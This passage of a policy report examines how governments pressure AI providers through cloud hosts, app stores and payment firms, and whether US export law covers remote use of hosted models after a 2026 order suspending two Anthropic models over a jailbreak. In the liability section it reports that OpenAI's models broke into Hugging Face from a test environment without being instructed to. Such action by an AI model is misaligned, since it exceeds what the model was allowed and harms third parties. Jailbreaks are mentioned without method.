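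Early effects suggest that many companies are taking the rule seriously. Two weeks after it took effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put related loans on hold. The rule does not ban those shipments outright, so suppliers and lenders appear to have stopped more business than they had to while they work out what it allows. Their caution makes the rule more powerful but less precise.

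BIS issued the rule before asking for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The threshold and the treatment of linked data centres could still change.

### Renting chips and reselling models

A cloud company's knowledge and control depend heavily on what it sells. If it rents out chips, the customer brings its own model, and the company may see little more than how much the chips are used. If it resells a hosted model, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock, it can check individual requests and withdraw one model without affecting the customer's other services.

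The November rule mainly covers renting chips. A Chinese company that sends questions to a hosted model also uses computing power indirectly, but few customers' questions would take more than 750 H200s to answer. A threshold for computing power would therefore do little for a government worried about what a model tells its users. That government would have to give the reseller rules about customers, logs or dangerous requests, and decide whether the reseller or the AI company was responsible for each.

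Letting a cloud company judge an AI provider can be risky because the company may have a financial stake in the outcome. Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, reseller, investor and competitor. When it reported the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5, it could lose money from a shutdown, but it could also gain if customers switched from Claude to its own Nova models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how these interests affected its decision to call officials.

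Officials should want cloud companies to warn them of serious flaws, because the company that finds one may be the first to know. Officials can reduce the conflict of interest by asking a government laboratory to reproduce the finding. A law could also stop a cloud provider from using what it learns as an inspector to improve its own models or win customers.

### App stores

An app store can block new downloads of an app even if its provider has no local office. The DeepSeek app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January 2025, the day after the regulator asked DeepSeek about its use of personal data. On 30 January the regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. People who already had the app could at first keep using it, and others could open the website.

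South Korea got more from DeepSeek. In February 2025 its privacy regulator announced that the company had agreed to suspend new downloads while it brought the app into line with Korean law, though existing users kept their access. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension. DeepSeek wanted new Korean users, so the threat of keeping its app out of the stores gave the regulator some leverage even without cutting off existing users.

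Germany left app stores to decide whether to remove DeepSeek. In May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked the company either to stop unlawfully sending Germans' data to China or to withdraw its app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The law required the two companies to consider her report promptly but not to agree with it. Apple and Google therefore had to judge whether a Chinese chatbot complied with European privacy law, a question that regulators and courts are better equipped to answer.

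Removing an app also doesn't stop people from using the model if the developer has published its weights. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their own clouds in the same week that DeepSeek's app disappeared from app stores in Italy. This could be a good outcome for a privacy regulator, since customers could use the model without sending their data to DeepSeek, but it would defeat the purpose for an official worried about the model's dangerous abilities.

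The US law on TikTok goes furthest. In April 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores to distribute or update the app, and for hosting companies to support it, unless ByteDance sold its American business. The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each American who used TikTok because of a company's violation. TikTok had 170 million American users, so a company that ignored the law could have owed up to $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025.

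TikTok went offline in the United States late the next day and disappeared from both stores. It came back within about 14 hours, after Trump promised to delay enforcement, but Apple and Google kept it out of their stores until 13 February. In early February, while the app was still missing from the stores, the internet company Cloudflare estimated that TikTok's American traffic had recovered to about 90% of its earlier level. Losing hosting stopped the service for everyone, while removal from the stores mostly affected new users and updates. A longer removal would have hurt more, as people replaced their phones and old versions stopped working.

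Apple and Google restored TikTok after the attorney general assured them that the government would not enforce the law against them. Trump extended the delay several times, and a joint venture with American investors took over much of the app's US business in January 2026. The law had given officials enormous power over intermediaries, and for a year the president decided when to use it. Apple and Google had to trust that neither he nor a later president would claim the penalties after all.

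An episode involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, tested whether the app stores would act against a large American company. In January 2026, users made Grok produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X until their owner dealt with the problem, but both apps stayed in the stores. Indonesia and Malaysia instead had internet providers block Grok, and restored access within weeks, after X promised new safeguards. By then, X had limited how all users could edit images of real people.

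The blocks may have helped, but X was also facing investigations in Britain and the EU, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered most. The stores did worse with lesser-known apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit, found dozens of apps that used AI to make people in photographs appear undressed. Apple and Google had reviewed those apps and taken a share of their sales, and they removed many of them only after the nonprofit asked about them.

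### Payment firms

Payment firms can put pressure on a company without controlling its servers. The best-known case in AI involves Civitai, a website where people share models for making images. Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content in the spring of 2025 to satisfy its payment partners, but its card processor still stopped serving it in May. The site banned models that imitate real people, stayed online and turned to other forms of payment, such as cryptocurrency. The processor was apparently protecting its own business rather than following a government order.

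Older cases in other industries show how much cutting off a service can achieve. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after *The New York Times* reported that the site carried videos of child abuse. Within days, Pornhub removed millions of videos uploaded by unverified users, the kind of change governments had struggled for years to get. But payment companies can also restrict lawful material. In July 2025 the game store Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it dealt with its payment processors' concerns, although the campaign behind the dispute had started by objecting to a single violent game.

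Visa, Mastercard and PayPal also cut off WikiLeaks in December 2010, after it published secret US diplomatic messages. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of a crime. Its payment partner in Iceland sued, and in April 2013 the country's Supreme Court ordered the company that had handled its Visa payments to resume the service. WikiLeaks had kept publishing, but by then it had gone more than two years without most of its usual ways of receiving donations.

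A payment cut-off would affect AI companies unevenly. Small developers and individual subscribers often pay by card, while large businesses can pay by bank transfer or through their cloud bill. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so blocking card payments would barely inconvenience its users. Cutting off a company's payments would also take longer to work than closing its cloud account, because a company with enough cash could keep its servers running for months.

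### Limits on official pressure

Payment firms and cloud hosts depend on the goodwill of many regulators, so a letter from officials is often enough to get them to act. In August 2025, 47 state and territorial attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving sellers of AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Most people would support that aim, but an official could use the same method against a company whose opinions the government dislikes.

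The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance policies the NRA, a gun-rights group, offered its members. Some of the policies were illegal. The NRA said that after a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Vullo told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider whether ties to such groups could hurt their reputations. Lloyd's and two insurance companies ended or limited their business with the NRA.

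The court ruled unanimously that the NRA had a plausible free-speech claim under the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but may not threaten a company to make it punish the group for its views. To tell persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. Even though some of the insurance was illegal, officials were not allowed to use the investigation to suppress the NRA's speech.

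The ruling would probably protect an AI company if a regulator offered a cloud host an easier merger review in return for dropping the company over its political statements. It offers much less protection against an order based on a real security risk, such as a licence requirement for chips or a demand to block a dangerous jailbreak. The difficult cases will be those where officials have both motives. A company that had criticised the government might suspect retaliation when officials cited a security problem, and a court would have to decide how much the criticism influenced their decision.

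A direct order can also violate the First Amendment. In September 2020 the Commerce Department tried to ban the Chinese messaging app WeChat from American app stores and stop companies from hosting it or carrying its payments in the United States. A federal judge in California blocked the ban the night before it was due to start, because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute and the government had little evidence that a total ban was necessary. The TikTok law survived partly because Congress had debated the risk, offered ByteDance a way to comply and allowed months for a sale. An AI law aimed at intermediaries would have a better chance in court if it also gave the targeted company a way to comply and time to do so.

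*Vullo* is also a slow and uncertain remedy. The NRA sued in 2018, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time. A company that loses its host or payment processor could fail long before such a case ends. The company also has to show that the official caused the loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown a clear enough link between that pressure and the removal of their posts.

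The link between government pressure and a company's decision is sometimes easy to find. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, and that Apple had done so. Bondi said the app put officers at risk, and Apple said it had received information from law enforcement about safety risks. The developer, Joshua Aaron, sued in December, arguing that the government had coerced Apple into suppressing protected speech. Developers have much less evidence when officials make such demands privately.

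## The case for keeping government powers few and narrow

If officials can quietly press Apple to remove an app, they can put the same pressure on a company whose AI model hundreds of millions of people use. Free-market institutes, trade associations, civil-liberties groups and open-source developers disagree about much, but many want government powers over such models to stay few and narrow.

The R Street Institute argues that the June order against Anthropic will matter long after the dispute is over, because any later administration can use the same tool against any company that becomes inconvenient, without having to show actual harm. Even people who trust the current officials therefore have to consider how their successors might use it. The institute's Adam Thierer has long argued for "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as the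 view that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted laws deal with specific abuses.

### Physical goods and online accounts

Officials who control chip exports can record serial numbers, assess security at the buyer's facilities, and visit later to see whether the chips are still there. The R Street Institute thinks export controls work only with physical checks like these, and a customer of a hosted model receives nothing physical to inspect. Customers sign up with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality. A virtual private network can disguise their location, and an American can forward the model's answers to a foreigner.

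Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, replies that export rules have long covered software, source code and electronic transfers of unpublished technical data. Checks on physical goods also fail, and smuggling prompted the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make companies track their AI chips. Axios reported in September that ITI, a trade association whose members include Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, had asked Congress to drop that bill and two other export bills from the annual defence bill, and that Anthropic had left the association over the request. Much of the industry therefore opposes tighter controls on physical goods too, so the difficulty of policing software cannot be its only objection.

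A hosted model can be shut off faster than chips can be recalled. The June order stopped two models worldwide within hours, but it could not separate foreign users from Americans. The argument about physical checks is therefore strong against orders that depend on who the user is, but much weaker against orders to repair or withdraw a model.

### Lawful speech and lawful work

An order to withdraw a general-purpose model also stops all the lawful work people do with it. *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from the security research community AI Village, points out that attackers are exploiting newly reported software flaws faster and faster. Independent and open-source developers, many of whom are not US citizens, use AI coding agents to keep up. AI Village therefore thinks the order made American infrastructure less secure.

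EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that restricting access to AI models raises a First Amendment problem, since people need such tools to communicate and share ideas. It saw the same problem in export controls on encryption software, which it challenged in the 1990s, and it helped establish the principle that "code is speech".

Courts have not gone as far as that slogan suggests. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the earlier cases:

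- In *Bernstein* (1999), a professor needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. The judges held that its source code, the version people can read, was expressive because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion.
- In *Junger* (2000), another court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though the government may still regulate it because of what it does.
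- In *Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at the program's function.

The Third Circuit case concerned Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. The court held that anyone claiming First Amendment protection for code must show that the particular use of the code expresses ideas. It said judges should consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, why, and what the code communicates. The company lost because it had not explained its files well enough. It then asked the Supreme Court, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), to adopt the more generous rule from *Junger*.

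None of these cases fits a hosted model well, because its users never receive the code. They send questions and get replies, so their own freedom to write and to receive information is a better basis for a claim. A similar argument helped block the WeChat ban in 2020, but Fable's users, unlike many of WeChat's, could switch to alternatives such as Anthropic's other models or its competitors' products. A court might be more concerned about the order's breadth, because officials stopped every lawful request to stop one jailbreak, which a retrained classifier later blocked while the service was running.

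Some trade laws already protect access to information. US sanctions law, for example, exempts "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Legion, the customer that sued over the June order, argued that this exemption covers Fable. But officials based the order on a different statute that has no such exemption, and lawyers dispute whether that statute applies to remote access.

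### Investors and foreign customers

According to the R Street Institute, the June order showed other countries that the United States can cut off American models at any time without giving reasons. That encourages them to build their own or find other suppliers. In an August letter to the administration, five Democratic senators similarly argued that developers may delay releases and customers may keep American models out of important work. They also wrote that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise suggests that investors expected Chinese models to benefit, but other news may have caused it, and it is weak evidence of what customers did.

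American companies had complained about unpredictability before. In March, TechNet and three other trade associations told the White House that calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk had sent "a ripple of uncertainty" through the industry. They asked officials to use established procurement and statutory procedures instead. A court later ruled for Anthropic in that dispute.

So far there is little sign that these actions have reduced overall investment in American AI. Anthropic went ahead with its plans to sell shares and to spend up to $567 billion on computing power. The best evidence that government action can deter business is that customers and suppliers delayed or cancelled AI cloud business after the November rule on chips. BIS had published that rule, but companies may hold back until they understand a new rule, so publishing rules would reduce uncertainty without removing it. Any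 loss of foreign customers would take longer to show up, since a large company or a government may need years to change its systems.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, presents the view of open-source developers and their corporate allies. It opposes sweeping restrictions on how developers build models and argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. A business that runs its own copy of a model can keep working when officials order a provider to stop, but so can a criminal who runs one. Nvidia also profits from selling chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

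### Liability under ordinary law

Sceptics of new powers point out that AI companies and their customers already have to obey the law. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*, told a House subcommittee that every state has general laws that address real harm from AI. He cited the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which had said that existing rules on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI as they would to anything else. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, wants courts to hold organisations responsible for fraud or negligence whether a person or a machine caused the harm, and opposes separate liability law for AI.

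The International Center for Law & Economics argues that waiting for better information before regulating AI has what economists call option value, because AI's future is very uncertain and the costs of regulation can be hard to reverse. Meanwhile, courts can apply existing law to actual cases. This approach suits harms that are common and limited in size. If a bank's chatbot misleads customers about fees, the bank can compensate them, and other banks will learn from its mistake.

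Existing law fits some AI incidents badly, though. The main US hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, but nobody instructed OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face could instead sue for negligence, and would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care with its test environment. Free-speech law probably would not prevent such a suit, because the Third Circuit noted that the First Amendment does not absolutely protect manufacturers when defective code causes their products to do damage.

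Liability works worst for catastrophes, partly because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss from lawsuits is at most $50 million. A safeguard that removes the risk for $200 million would be well worth the money to society, but the company would not buy it just to avoid lawsuits. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers also have limited funds. The US government requires the owners of nuclear power plants to have a licence as well as insurance.

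Lawsuits also come too late to stop an attack that is under way. A foreign intelligence service that uses an American model to break into a power grid will not appear in an American court, and its victims may struggle to prove that the attack would have failed without the model. Waiting can preserve options, but Hoefer points out that a government cannot take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Thierer's principle already makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats, so the disagreement is about how much evidence officials need before they can use it.

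### Powers that sceptics would accept

Most of these groups would accept some government power. Thierer would let CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, oversee the safety and security of frontier models, with more authority and money from Congress. He is also open to light federal rules on transparency or liability. In exchange, he wants federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The R Street Institute has separately called for a set process for disclosing vulnerabilities in AI. Such a process might have given Amazon a better option in June than phoning senior officials.

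BSA (2026), a trade association of business software companies whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, gave the Senate Commerce Committee more detailed conditions. It would accept rules for models that could give expert-level help with advanced cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rules would cover a model only if its training used a very large amount of computing power and tests also showed a serious national security risk. BSA wants any duty to report incidents to be narrow, for example limited to the theft of a model's weights or unauthorised changes to them, with reports going to a single national body. A duty that narrow might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the kind of incident regulators most want to hear about.

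EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation, provided it is rational, evenhanded and no more burdensome than necessary. AI Village accepts that governments have a right to regulate their companies and technologies, but wants them to consult security experts before taking away defensive tools.

### Limits on emergency orders

Sceptics mostly object to how officials used their power in June. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that people must be able to know the rules in advance, officials must have clear legal authority, and the government must treat similar cases the same way. Frazier wants Congress to write these principles into an AI law. These principles, the senators' questions and Anthropic's own framework together suggest four limits on an emergency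 order.

| Limit | What happened in June 2026 | What officials would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The letter cited a risk of foreign military use without evidence | Describe the jailbreak, the feared harm and the fix they wanted |
| Time limit | The order had no end date and lasted 18 days | Let it expire unless they could justify an extension |
| Prompt court review | A customer sued on day 11, and the order ended a week later | Defend the order before a judge within days |
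| Equal treatment | The order covered only Anthropic's models | Apply the same test to comparable models |

Officials could give reasons without revealing how a jailbreak works. The coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish his AI framework, but accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. The US Senate letter also includes a question about how officials record the changes they informally tell companies to make to a model.

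BIS already has a time limit on temporary denial orders, which stop a company from exporting if officials expect an imminent violation. BIS must state what violation it expects, the order lasts no more than 180 days unless BIS renews it, and the company can appeal to an administrative law judge. Six months would be far too long for a hosted model that customers use every day. The federal court rule is a better guide, because an emergency order that a judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under that limit, the June order would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly eased it.

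Prompt court review would probably require a new law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the general statute that companies use to challenge federal agencies. So a company usually has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, and those cases are hard to win quickly.

Equal treatment is the hardest limit to apply. The R Street Institute says the jailbreak behind the June order also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which officials did not restrict. Hoefer distinguishes between a test that restricts only models that give adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere and one that restricts any model with a dangerous capability. If R Street is right about GPT-5.5, the first test would probably have allowed both models, and the second would have restricted both.

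A demand for equal treatment could therefore lead to more restrictions, the opposite of what most sceptics want. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the second test because it is easier to apply. Officials only have to test the model under review, whereas the first test requires them to know what every rival model can do, including foreign ones. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous under the second test.

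## Does existing export law cover remote use of a model?

An emergency order is unlawful if the law doesn't cover what it restricts, even if officials give reasons for the order and limit its length. Export law lets the Commerce Department control transfers of goods, software and technology. Fable's users received answers but never a copy of the model, so the June 2026 order depended on treating access to a model as an export. That reading is probably wrong for most users under the current rules, but no court has ruled on it.

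### The two powers behind the order

Lutnick's letter required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to the Bloomberg story in News Times. This wording covers places as well as people, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve an American customer working in Paris. A Chinese engineer with US permanent residence could have kept using the models inside the United States, because BIS does not count permanent residents as foreign persons.

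The BIS rule on military intelligence that Lutnick cited, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries such as Iran. It names some of its targets, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Outside the listed countries, it applies only to organisations that it names, so it is an odd rule to apply to a programmer in Toronto with no link to any of them.

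The government's best argument is that the models might be diverted. BIS has to find an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a military-intelligence user, and any foreign account could be a front for one. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that finding some factual basis. But the rule only lets BIS restrict "specific exports", and it is hard to describe every transfer to every foreigner as specific. BIS also reviews license applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for exports to the GRU but not for exports to a British hospital.

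Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The text on FindLaw expressly lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls by notifying an individual company, so Congress expected BIS to send letters like this one. However, the power covers only emerging technology that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security, and that process must include a public comment period. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review, which suggests that no such process had identified Fable or Mythos.

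The critics' reading is stronger on this point because the statute applies "interim" to the control and still requires the technology to be identified. Officials could argue that an interim power would be useless in an emergency if they had to finish a long public process first.

The four members of the US House of Representatives who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June also asked whether the department relied on § 4813(a)(15), a more general power to tell a company that it needs a licence. Using this power might solve the problem with the interagency process. But all of these powers apply to exports and similar transfers, so the department would still have to show that a user who sends a question to Fable receives an export.

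### What counts as an export

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, as a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares the technology or source code orally or in writing.

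If a company shows a visiting Brazilian engineer the unpublished plans for a controlled machine, that is a deemed export to Brazil. If she only watches the machine run from across the room and learns nothing about how it works, there is no release. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release.

The rules treat source code differently from object code, the version of a program that computers run and people can barely read. A company does not make a deemed export when it gives a foreign employee in California a controlled program as object code, but it would need to consider the export rules before sending the same file abroad.

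The June letter named the two models but not the part of the service that was the export. Rozenshtein considers the weights, the outputs and access to the running model. The choice determines who would need a licence if BIS controlled exports to every country:

| Person | Weights | Outputs | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who handles the weights | Yes | Only for controlled information | Yes |
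| Canadian programmer in Toronto | No | Only for controlled information | Yes |
| American programmer in Paris | No | Only for controlled information | Yes |
| American programmer in Ohio | No | No | No |

### The weights

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic emailed Fable's weights to Toronto, it would clearly be sending something out of the country. But a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so controlling them would mostly affect foreign staff. He points out that such a control might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

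There is some doubt whether export law covers even access by Anthropic's foreign staff. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify such an item. Weights also resemble object code, because a computer runs them and people cannot read them. If a court treated them as object code, Anthropic could share them with a foreign employee in California without making a deemed export.

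According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, and BIS's past classification of weights supports this. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091, where E stands for technology. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

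The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Reddie wrote in June 2026 that BIS was not enforcing the entry, which suggests that it had not been formally removed. If BIS revived it, a developer might need a licence to install a frontier model in a foreign data centre. Users who only sent questions to that model would not receive the weights, so the entry would not have supported the June order against them.

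### The model's outputs

A model's answers do cross borders, and Rozenshtein argues that an answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS decided that a company was not exporting software by letting customers use it on the company's servers without downloading it, but added that "there may be export of technology". If Fable sent someone in Moscow unpublished instructions for building a controlled attack tool, that could be an export, as it would be if an engineer emailed them.

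In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security told a cloud company that it was not the exporter of data that customers generated on its computers. Anthropic might cite this to argue that the user, not Anthropic, is responsible for what the model produces, but the comparison is fairly weak. The cloud company's customers ran their own programs, which the company could not see, while Anthropic checks every request and supplies the model that generates the answer.

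This theory has a good basis in the rules, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Most answers, such as a spreadsheet that Fable corrects for a Canadian user, contain nothing that export law controls. Harvard Law Review also points out that the letter neither mentioned individual outputs nor said which controlled items they would help someone develop.

Under this theory, officials defending a complete ban would have to argue that the safeguards were so unreliable that only cutting off every foreign user could stop dangerous answers. Rozenshtein calls this a prophylactic justification and notes that the two sides disagreed about the facts behind it. A court would need evidence of how often the jailbreak worked and what it produced. It would also have to decide whether BIS's power over exports allows it to block millions of harmless answers to stop a few controlled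 ones.

### Access to the running model

The order's full reach makes sense only if access is itself an export, but BIS had been telling companies otherwise since 2009. In its opinion that year, BIS concluded that renting out computing power is a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Anthropic's lack of nationality checks in June 2026 was therefore consistent with BIS's published advice to cloud companies.

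Two later opinions took a similar approach. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* summarises one from 2011, in which BIS said that a foreign technician who maintains a cloud company's servers does not receive a deemed export of the customers' files stored there. The 2014 opinion extended this approach to customers who could use every feature of a program over the internet.

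Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* uses Adobe Photoshop to show why this can seem odd. A foreign user can edit pictures on an American server exactly as if the program were installed at home. Yet nobody has exported Photoshop, because export law restricts the transfer of the program and the user has received only an edited picture.

Mayer Brown reported in June that companies widely rely on the three opinions, which were then still on BIS's website. The opinions do not bind BIS as firmly as a regulation would. Each answers questions about a particular service, and the 2009 opinion warns that different facts could lead to different obligations. The opinions depended on whether the customer received anything that export law controls, not on how dangerous the service was. Officials could say that a picture editor is nothing like a model that can write a cyberattack,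 which is a good reason to want a new rule.

BIS could change its interpretation, and courts may give it some leeway on national security. But punishing a company for doing what BIS had said was allowed would be harder. For ordinary use of a hosted model, the view that access alone is not an export is considerably stronger than the opposite view.

BIS can restrict some services without treating them as exports. In the 2009 opinion, it warned that a cloud company needs a licence if it knows its service will directly help somebody make chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles. In *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), BIS implemented a further power in the 2018 Act, which covers Americans' activities connected with foreign military-intelligence services.

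If Anthropic learned that an account belonged to the GRU, it would probably need a licence to keep serving that account, even if every answer was harmless. This power fits Lutnick's concern about military intelligence much better than the export rule he used. It could not easily justify cutting off every foreigner, though, because most foreigners have no connection with a military intelligence service. Mayer Brown does not list this power among the letter's legal grounds.

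### Extracting a model's abilities

According to Harvard Law Review, the government will probably argue that access can amount to a release because it allows distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, so it would struggle to argue in court that the danger isn't real. Hoefer cites a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group might distil Mythos.

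BIS has said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. It excludes object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a hosted model a controlled release.

This works well for a customer who asks Fable a few dozen questions, but less well for a laboratory that has already sent millions. The laboratory is already extracting information, and officials could argue that those answers together reveal how to build a similar model. It still hasn't received Fable's weights or source code, so it is unclear whether a court would agree. Even if one did, the argument would justify restricting only mass querying or companies known to distil.

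### Published software and sanctions law

BIS's rules exclude software that its maker has published, which, according to Harvard Law Review, gives Anthropic a plausible defence. This defence seems weaker than the argument about access, because software normally counts as published when anyone can obtain it and pass it on. Fable's users could do neither, and Mythos 5 was not open to the public. The exclusion still creates a problem for the government. If using Fable meant receiving it, Anthropic had already given it to hundreds of millions of people, which would resemble publication.

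The president also has sanctions powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. They cover many transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. Officials who wanted to deny AI services to Russia could therefore use sanctions without proving that remote access to a model is an export.

Sanctions would have been a poor basis for the June order, which covered Canada and Britain as well as Russia. An existing emergency order on information technology, considered in the Harvard Law Review, was written mainly to stop risky imports and requires officials to identify foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of BIS's "is informed" letter.

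The sanctions exemption for "informational materials" may matter to the June order. Section 4817, one of the order's two grounds, forbids the commerce secretary to use that section to control exports the exemption protects, although Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as a limit that BIS's rules lack. The exemption may not protect AI answers, because Harvard Law Review describes it as covering materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer after the user asks. The other ground, the military-intelligence rule, has no similar clause, so the government could still have relied on it.

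### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may decide whether export law covers remote use before a court does. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the 2018 Act.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The use counts only if the commerce secretary determines that it could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Unlike Lutnick's letter, the bill would not cover an American working in Paris. The definition includes negligent access, which would give providers a strong reason to check who their customers are, although the bill would not make criminal convictions easier.

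Supporters of the bill are mainly concerned about chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) argues that foreign adversaries can use the internet to rent advanced AI chips that they are not allowed to buy. The bill's definition of remote access is broad enough that officials could probably apply it to hosted models too, by treating the weights as the item and a user's questions as access to them. A provider might respond that its customers access only a service built around the weights. Congress could prevent that dispute by mentioning AI models in the bill.

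Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. The bill is useful evidence of what House members believed, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. A court would probably give more weight to the 2018 Act and to BIS's own opinions.

The bill would not guarantee a fairer process. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional committees about planned regulations on remote access, the risk behind them and their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval. The bill also extends BIS's power to notify individual companies that they need a licence, and the duty to consult mentions only regulations, so BIS might be able to send another private letter without consulting Congress first.

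The bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in early August 2026, according to Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027. BIS avoided the legal question in its November 2026 rule by regulating the chips in data centres instead of remote access to them.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, nearly put the question before a judge. The San Jose company used Fable 5 to build and run its drafting and case-management software for lawyers. In its complaint, filed in Washington on 23 June 2026, the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

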